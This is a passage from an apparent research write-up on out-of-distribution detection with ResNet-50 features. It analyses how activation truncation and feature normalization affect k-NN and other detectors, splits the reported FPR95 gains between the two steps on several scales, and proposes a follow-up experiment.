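| MSP | 50.06% | 55.72% | 86.88% | 87.27% |
| Energy | 39.62% | 32.69% | 90.42% | 93.07% |
| ViM | 37.04% | 26.06% | 91.91% | 94.83% |
| k-NN | 44.38% | 42.42% | 90.27% | 89.46% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.34% | 47.90% | 90.20% | 88.27% |
| SSD | 42.92% | 56.17% | 90.95% | 83.77% |

ViM combines the energy score with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

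For k-NN, truncation lowers FPR95 by only 2 points and also lowers AUROC slightly. The results with and without truncation come from different papers, which may have used different values of k or reference sets, so a change this small may not be due to truncation. The contrast between scores that use the logits and distance scores is clearer. The first group, Energy and ViM, improves on both measures. Of the three distance scores, k-NN improves only on FPR95, while Mahalanobis and SSD get worse on both measures, SSD by a wide margin.

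This pattern fits the idea that an argument about logits does not carry over to distances. It could also result from truncating the test features but not the training features. A Gaussian fitted to untruncated features may treat a truncated ID vector as unusual. Similarly, in the table of truncation choices, truncating only the test vectors moved the ID vector away from its reference vector. Park, Jung and Teoh describe ReAct as clipping hidden activations but do not say whether they also clipped the features used to fit these detectors.

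The difference between the k-NN results probably has several causes. Even without truncation, k-NN has an FPR95 of 38.47% in the tests of Sun and colleagues and 44.38% in those of Park and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.10% for their SupCon network, so the released weights may differ slightly from those they used. The truncation cutoff may also differ. A missing normalization step is an unlikely cause, since raw distances on this kind of network had an FPR95 close to 100%.

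When Park and colleagues combined k-NN with their negative-aware norm, truncation brought a gain of 4.3 points, between these two extremes, but that gain may have depended on using truncation and the norm together.

### Clipping only the training features

If training images have spikes, a detector might benefit from clipping the reference set and leaving test images alone. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a method that does this. It works separately on each unit:

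1. Compute the average activation μⱼ of unit j over the training images.
2. Compute how far each training activation lies from this average, ignoring the sign.
3. Take a high percentile of these deviations as the limit dⱼ.
4. Replace any training activation above μⱼ + dⱼ or below μⱼ − dⱼ with the nearer of these two values.

The detector then computes distances to the clipped vectors. ReAct uses one cutoff for all units, so it may barely affect a unit whose activations are usually low, while the method of Liu and colleagues adapts to each unit's range. Their method can also raise unusually low activations, but this will rarely happen in a ResNet. If a unit's activations are exponentially distributed, the lower limit is negative whenever the method keeps more than about 86% of the values, so only high activations change.

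On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the method lowered the FPR95 of k-NN by 5.65 points on iNaturalist. On Textures, where distance methods already worked well, it maintained or slightly improved their results. NNGuide and ViM also improved, but k-NN improved the most on average.

This is evidence that extreme activations in the training data can hurt k-NN. The method doesn't remove spikes from test images, so removing them from OOD test images can't explain the gain. Liu and colleagues also report that their method improves detectors that already use truncation, so the two operations are not completely redundant.

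Their explanation is that extreme training features are too close to outliers. They divided the training features into typical and extreme ones and measured distances within a single unit. ID images were closer on average to the typical features than OOD images were, but images from iNaturalist were closer to the extreme features than ID images were. This covers only one of 2,048 units, and a training image with an extreme activation in one unit may be ordinary in the rest. If the method clipped 5% of the values in each unit, it would change about 100 activations in an average training vector.

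The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from changes in vector length. The published algorithm includes no normalization step, and clipping high activations shortens the reference vectors. If the distances were computed on unnormalized vectors, the gain could come from the reference vectors having more similar lengths. If Liu and colleagues clipped vectors that were already normalized, the vectors would no longer have exactly unit length, but length would have a smaller effect. Repeating the test with normalization after clipping would isolate the effect of direction.

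### Dividing the 73-point improvement

Two yes-or-no choices, normalization and truncation, give four possible detectors. The results of Sun and colleagues cover three of them, all on the SupCon ResNet-50:

| Average FPR95 | Without truncation | With truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | about 99.5% (implied) | not reported |
| Normalized distance | 38.47% | 26.45% |

The value for raw distance follows from the 61.05-point gain in the normalization experiment. FPR95 falls by about 73 points from the worst detector to the best, 61 with normalization and another 12 with truncation. These figures suggest but do not establish that normalization is responsible for 84% of the improvement and truncation for 16%.

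These percentages depend on adding normalization first. If truncation were added first, it would be credited with the difference between 99.5% and the missing result for truncation alone, and normalization would be credited with the rest. The table shows the split for three hypothetical values of the missing result.

| FPR95 of the truncated raw distance | Credit to truncation, if first | Credit to normalization, if second |
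|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 points | 68.6 points |
| 60% | 39.5 points | 33.6 points |
| 30% | 69.5 points | 3.6 points |

At 60%, truncation would contribute 12 points if applied second and almost 40 if applied first. The two operations would then be correcting some of the same errors. Averaged over both orders, truncation would account for about 26 of the 73 points.

#### What the missing result might be

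Truncation reduces differences in vector length, so it could achieve part of what normalization does. Suppose the activations in a ResNet-50 follow the exponential distribution described above, with an average of 0.45 in one image and 0.90 in another. The second vector is twice as long as the first, but only about 1.4 times as long after truncation at c = 1, because more of its activations exceed the cutoff. Truncation would therefore move long ID vectors closer to the rest of the reference set, and the raw distance might work better.

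Truncation might also fail to help without normalization. Raw k-NN fails when short OOD vectors lie near a few short training vectors, and truncation does not lengthen any vector. If a short OOD vector has spikes, truncation shortens it and may reduce its raw distance. The missing FPR95 could then stay near 99.5%, and truncation would help only after normalization had removed differences in length.

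These arguments conflict, so we can't reasonably estimate the fourth result from the three known ones. Changing the network could also change the split, since normalization matters less when feature norms vary little. Sun and colleagues report k-NN results for a cross-entropy ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but only without truncation.

#### Why the split depends on the scale

Even if the order is fixed, percentage points are not the only way to compare the two steps. FPR95 can't rise above 100%, so it hardly changes when a very poor detector gets even worse. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose ID and OOD distances are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the average OOD distance is d standard deviations above the average ID distance. Then

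FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal. The published values of 38.47% and 26.45% correspond to d = 1.94 and d = 2.27. The model then predicts AUROC values of 91.5% and 94.6%, fairly close to the published 90.91% and 93.76%. For the raw distance, d is about −0.95, which means that OOD images are typically closer to the training data than ID images are.

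Lowering d by 1 from this value would raise FPR95 by less than half a point. Raising d by 1 from 1.94 would lower FPR95 by almost 29 points. Measured by the change in d, normalization accounts for an even larger part of the improvement than it does in percentage points. Measured by the factor by which each step reduces FPR95, it accounts for less:

| Way of measuring | Normalization | Truncation | Share due to truncation |
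|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of FPR95 | 61.1 | 12.0 | 16% |
| Separation d between averages | 2.88 | 0.34 | 10% |
| Factor by which FPR95 falls | 2.59 | 1.45 | 28% |

The last share uses logarithms so that the two factors add up. The best scale depends on the purpose. Someone who runs the detector may care most about the number of accepted outliers, while d is more useful for studying how the distances change. Normalization has the larger effect on all three scales when it comes first, but its exact share depends on the scale.

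### An experiment that would separate direction, length and spikes

Existing experiments separate some of these factors, but for scores other than k-NN distance. The rescaling test in *Mahalanobis++* changes only length, while ranked activation shift removes both spikes and differences in length. Separating the factors for k-NN requires changing each one independently on the same features.

The missing result in the two-by-two table is the minimum. It requires no new training, because the features can be stored once and modified afterwards. The same stored features would also allow a more informative test. Every vector has a direction and a length, so an experimenter can combine the direction of the original or truncated vector with any of three lengths:

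| FPR95 on the SupCon ResNet-50 | Original length | Length after truncation | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original direction | about 99.5% (implied) | to be measured | 38.47% |
| Truncated direction | to be measured | to be measured | 26.45% |

The middle result in the second row is for the missing detector, which truncates activations but does not normalize features. The other two new results would show why it works or fails. Combining the original directions with the truncated lengths would measure how much truncation helps by making lengths more similar. Combining the truncated directions with the original lengths would measure how much changing the directions helps while the lengths still distort the distances.

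Three further comparisons would help to explain the 12-point gain:

- **Which vectors to truncate.** The experiment should truncate the test images, the reference set and both. If truncating only the reference set produces most of the gain, extreme training features are the main problem, as Liu and colleagues argue. If the gain requires truncating test images, spikes in those images must matter.
- **A fixed or proportional cutoff.** A cutoff of 2.2 times each image's average activation would be about 1 for a typical image in the earlier exponential example, but it would rise and fall with the length of the vector. Multiplying a vector by a constant would then leave its truncated direction unchanged. If this cutoff worked as well as a fixed one, the gain could not depend on length. If the fixed cutoff worked much better, information about length would be a likely reason.
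- **ID and OOD distances.** Plotting both before and after truncation would show whether outliers move away from the training data or ID images move closer to it.

The rescaling test from *Mahalanobis++*, which multiplies all OOD vectors by the same factor, could check the role of length more directly. Rescaling has no effect on normalized k-NN alone, so if the vectors are truncated at a fixed cutoff before normalization, any change in FPR95 would come from length affecting how much truncation changes their direction.

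The evaluation should choose the cutoff without looking at the OOD test sets, and results at several percentiles would show how sensitive the gain is to this choice. It should use the same k in every comparison, with a second run that tunes k for each detector on validation data. It should include NINCO, which contains no objects from ImageNet classes. It should also report FPR95 and AUROC for each test set, since an average could hide a large gain on Textures and a loss elsewhere.

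The experiment should use more than one network, because differences between networks are a greater concern than sampling error. With 10,000 OOD images, sampling error in FPR95 has a standard error of less than half a point, so the original 12-point gain is too large to be due to the choice of images. The networks should include the released SupCon ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy and several transformers. A transformer's features can have large negative values, which ReAct does not truncate, so the transformers should also be tested with a version that limits activations in both directions.
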